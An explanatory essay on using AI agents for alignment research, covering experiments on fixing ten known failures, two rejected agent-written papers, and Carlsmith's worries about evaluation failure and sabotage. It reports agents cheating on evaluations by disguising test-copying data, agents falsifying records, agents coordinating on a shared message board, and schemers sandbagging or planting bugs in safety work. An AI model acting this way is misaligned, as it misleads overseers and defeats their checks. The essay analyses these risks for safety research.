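Suppose a model agrees with users even when they are wrong, a failure called sycophancy. A researcher guesses that the model learned this because people gave higher ratings to answers they already agreed with. She proposes retraining it on conversations in which the user is mistaken, writes the code, trains the model and measures how often it still agrees with mistaken users. Then she has to interpret the result, since the model may have become more honest or may just have learned to contradict people. Someone then has to combine her result with many others and decide whether the model is safe to release.

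Automated alignment research means having AI do more and more of these steps. Agents can already read earlier work, suggest ideas, write the code and run the experiments. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute expect that at first people will keep setting the targets and writing the overall safety assessment. Later, agents would also propose new lines of research and write the assessments, and people would act more like a body that funds research and judges the results.

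They also distinguish "crisp" tasks, where experts reliably agree on what counts as success, from "fuzzy" ones, where reasonable experts may disagree. Writing the code for the sycophancy experiment is crisp, while deciding whether a very capable model is safe is fuzzy, because a developer can't test the model by deploying it where it could do serious harm.

### Ten known failures

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) reports an experiment at Anthropic on well-defined tasks. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix ten failures in small open-weight models: sycophancy, deception, hallucination, reward hacking, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations, hiding uncertainty, giving in to jailbreaks, and obeying instructions hidden in a document or web page.

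Four agents surveyed the existing research. Five others then worked on each failure in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent chose a method, described it in a short paper before seeing any results, and submitted its code to an AI monitor for approval. It then had about 30 minutes on one chip to train the model. A separate evaluator scored the trained model, and the agent posted the result for the others to build on.

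Each failure had three to five tests. On each test, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the model's old score and a perfect score a method closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. The overall score is the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any one of them is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving only one test. The evaluator also disqualified methods that made the model clearly worse at maths, general knowledge or following instructions.

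For all ten failures, the top method also improved the model on a test the agents had never seen. The methods worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and they nearly always reduced the failure in conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. These are good signs that the models' behaviour really changed. But the failures didn't disappear, and in comparison runs on sycophancy, the complete system closed only 23–29% of the gap.

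Another test was closer to what a company would need. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. Sonnet 5 had used the same audit to choose among more than 50 attempts, so the 65% probably overstates the model's performance.

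### Did AI beat the human researchers?

For comparison, 28 people with an average of two and a half years of experience in AI safety contributed 30 ideas on seven of the failures. Each person had up to eight hours. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to surpass the best human idea. On three of the seven, no human idea scored above zero without making the model clearly worse at something else.

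Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, for two reasons. The human researchers submitted an idea without the chance to see how it performed and improve it, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The AI result is also the best of about 150 methods for each failure, so it partly reflects luck. If 150 methods all had a true score of 20%, and random variation typically moved a measured score by two percentage points, the best measured score would probably be about 25%.

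Researchers at frontier companies, with more time and more at stake, might also have had better ideas. But AI's ideas don't need to be better than people's if a company can test 150 of them cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 for a researcher. Giving the agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference.

The agents mostly used familiar approaches. Of their methods for reducing sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on published work.

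Anthropic's checks also found that the agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. Most of these agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but a few tried to disguise training data that copied a test. None of the winning methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from this cheating. However, Claude Opus 4.8 did both the research and the final check for cheating, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating the model couldn't recognise in its own work.

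### Would the agents find an eleventh failure?

People chose the ten failures in advance and had already built tests for them, so fixing them doesn't show that agents can find an unknown failure. The test that the agents never saw contained new questions about an old failure, and handling those is much easier than discovering a new failure. An earlier version of the paper was titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The current title limits the claim to "well-characterized" failures, which fits the evidence better.

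The automated researchers have no score to improve when a problem has no test. A team with only these ten sets of tests would have had no reason to look for isolated agents setting up a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July.

Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict which failures the next generation of AI will have, using earlier generations for practice. This is worth trying, but a model that learns from past failures may be worst at predicting failures unlike them. They also suggest having AI turn a few examples of a newly discovered failure into a realistic test. That would save time, but somebody would still have to discover the failure first.

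Some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. In 48 hours, an agent can run at most 96 half-hour training runs, but only one two-day experiment. Chen and colleagues therefore worry that alignment may improve more slowly than capabilities, where feedback is easier to get.

### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on research that has no automatic score. They gave agents the questions from two teams' unpublished papers, without the answers. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how to control them. The other was about detecting when the data in a table no longer resembles the data a model learned from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of AI credit and rented chips for its experiments. Researchers from the original teams then graded the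 results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

The agents did all the engineering. They surveyed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The graders found the agents' first ideas reasonable and similar to their own early approaches, but gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents ran into trouble when their first ideas didn't work. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours, based on small experiments. It then argued that the kind of detector it had failed to build couldn't exist, which its grader called "a huge leap". Both agents finished with more than half of their AI credit unspent.

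Each agent could consult an AI reviewer, which never accepted a draft and identified many of the faults that the human graders later found. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence. The agents had days to do work that took the original researchers months, but the graders objected mainly to poorly chosen data and bad reasoning, which more time wouldn't necessarily have fixed. Newer models might do better, although a repeat of the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar results.

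The main experiments in both studies used Claude Opus 4.8, so much of the difference probably comes from the tasks. Anthropic's agents soon learned whether an idea had worked. The agents in the other study had to decide for themselves whether a bad result meant a bad idea or a bad experiment. They were also held to a higher standard, because they had to match months of expert work rather than a one-day proposal.

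Better AI reviewers might supply the missing score. The agents' reviewer correctly rejected every draft, but all the drafts were bad, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

### When people can't tell good research from bad

Carlsmith counts two problems among the most serious objections to using AI for safety work. The first is evaluation failure, where people can't tell good safety research from work that only looks good. This can happen even if the model intends no harm, because it may have learned to write what its reviewers like or may produce an argument that nobody knows how to judge.

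How serious this is depends on how people check the work. Carlsmith describes three kinds of research:

- In "number-go-up" research, people check whether a score improved, as in Anthropic's experiment.
- In "normal science", they use experiments and mathematics to test an explanation.
- In "conceptual research", they can only think and argue about it. Much philosophy is like this, and so is some work on how a future AI might go wrong.

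Alignment research includes all three. Research is conceptual in this sense when there is no good way to check it, however much thought it takes to produce. Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance in the ordinary sense, but it doesn't count here because physicists could test its predictions.

Bowkis and colleagues think mistakes by AIs doing research may be harder to spot than mistakes by human researchers. If developers train a model on reviewers' approval, it learns to avoid the mistakes that reviewers notice and keeps making the others. It may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Even sound studies can lead to a bad conclusion. Ten studies might each find that a model is honest, but if all ten assume that the model can't recognise a test, together they provide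 much weaker evidence than ten independent studies.

Carlsmith replies that this problem extends beyond safety. Companies also need to judge AI's work on new drugs, business strategies and AI capabilities, so they have good reason to spend money on solving it. He admits that they might solve it too late.

His other reply is that developers should first automate the research that experiments can check, and then use that research to find better ways of judging the rest. For example, they could keep recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and test whether debate between AI systems helps people find them. These experiments are useful because the experimenters know the right answers. Developers would still have to take it partly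 on faith that the same methods work for a question about a new model that nobody can answer yet.

In a discussion of Carlsmith's essay, one reader pointed out that people can usually confirm a gap that an AI finds in a piece of research, but if it finds none, they can't confirm that the research has no gaps. Carlsmith answered that, unless the AI is deliberately holding back, the same difficulty arises when people ask it for a better model design. That is true, but a company that misses a better design only loses some efficiency, while one that misses a danger may lose control of its model.

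### When a model does worse on purpose

The second objection is sabotage. A model that sought power could do safety research badly while doing other work well, because successful safety research would get in its way. It might plant an error in the code or sandbag by withholding its best ideas.

| | Evaluation failure | Sabotage |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Training or reviewers reward work that only looks good | The model is trying to make the research fail |
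| Work affected | Anything that is hard to check | Safety research in particular |
| Evidence | Reviewers miss planted mistakes, or approved results don't hold up | The model does worse when it believes the work is for safety |
| Effect of better checking | Solves most of the problem | Catches bad work, but may not reveal ideas the model withholds |

A developer could look for sabotage by changing only the stated purpose of a task. Suppose the developer gives a model 400 programming tasks and says that half of them, chosen at random, are for a system that detects misbehaving AI. The model completes 60% of the ordinary tasks but only 45% of the safety-labelled ones. Because the labels are random, difficulty is very unlikely to explain a gap that large. Finding no gap would be much weaker evidence against sabotage, because the model might have recognised the test.

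Catching a particular act of sabotage is harder. Redwood Research's *Research sabotage in ML codebases* reports that neither frontier models nor people assisted by AI reliably caught sabotage in a set of research projects.

Carlsmith sees three ways to get useful research despite this risk. One is that the first models able to do expert alignment research may not be schemers, meaning models that secretly work against people to gain power. He thought it quite unlikely that the models of 2025 were scheming, and he notes that much research consists of limited tasks that don't require long-term goals. The attack on Hugging Face a year later doesn't refute this, since METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how a test was scored. But some of them falsified records, so developers shouldn't assume that their research agents are honest.

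If the models do scheme, developers may be able to detect it and train it out of them. If that fails, they could try to get good work from a scheming model by checking everything it produces and limiting what else it can do. Carlsmith finds this option frightening. He would first look for another plan, such as slowing down, and would use a scheming model only until its research allowed developers to rule out scheming in later models. This approach would work best for research that experiments can check, so it would help least with conceptual questions.

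### Why capability research may benefit first

Carlsmith accepts that capability research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. More of it has a clear score, which makes a large difference to how much AI can speed it up. Suppose AI makes the scored part of research ten times faster and people still have to do the rest:

overall speed-up = 1 / (s / 10 + 1 − s)

Here, s is the share of research time spent on work with a clear score. If s is 90% for capability research and 50% for safety research, capability research becomes 5.3 times faster and safety research only 1.8 times faster. Even if AI did the scored half of safety research instantly, the overall speed would only double. These shares are invented, and capability research also has parts without a clear score. The rejected paper on data tables, for example, was ordinary machine learning.

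OpenAI's success rates for its agents and METR's assessment of Anthropic both suggest that AI is contributing more to research. But neither measures the share of a company's research that AI does or separates safety research from the rest, so outsiders can't use them to tell whether the safety loop Carlsmith describes is keeping up with the capabilities loop.

The compute that companies give to safety is also hard to judge. OpenAI promised 20% to its former superalignment team, but that doesn't show how much safety researchers used. Even an accurate percentage would need interpreting. Carlsmith points out that alignment experiments often need much less compute than capability experiments, so a modest share might be enough for a lot of them, unless researchers had to repeat the first stage of training, which uses the most compute, to find out whether it produces scheming models.

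Alignment is a young field with limited compute, few examples of excellent work to train AI on, and few experts who can grade what the AI produces. A company could give safety a large share of its compute and still fall behind if it didn't also pay people to build new tests and judge the results.
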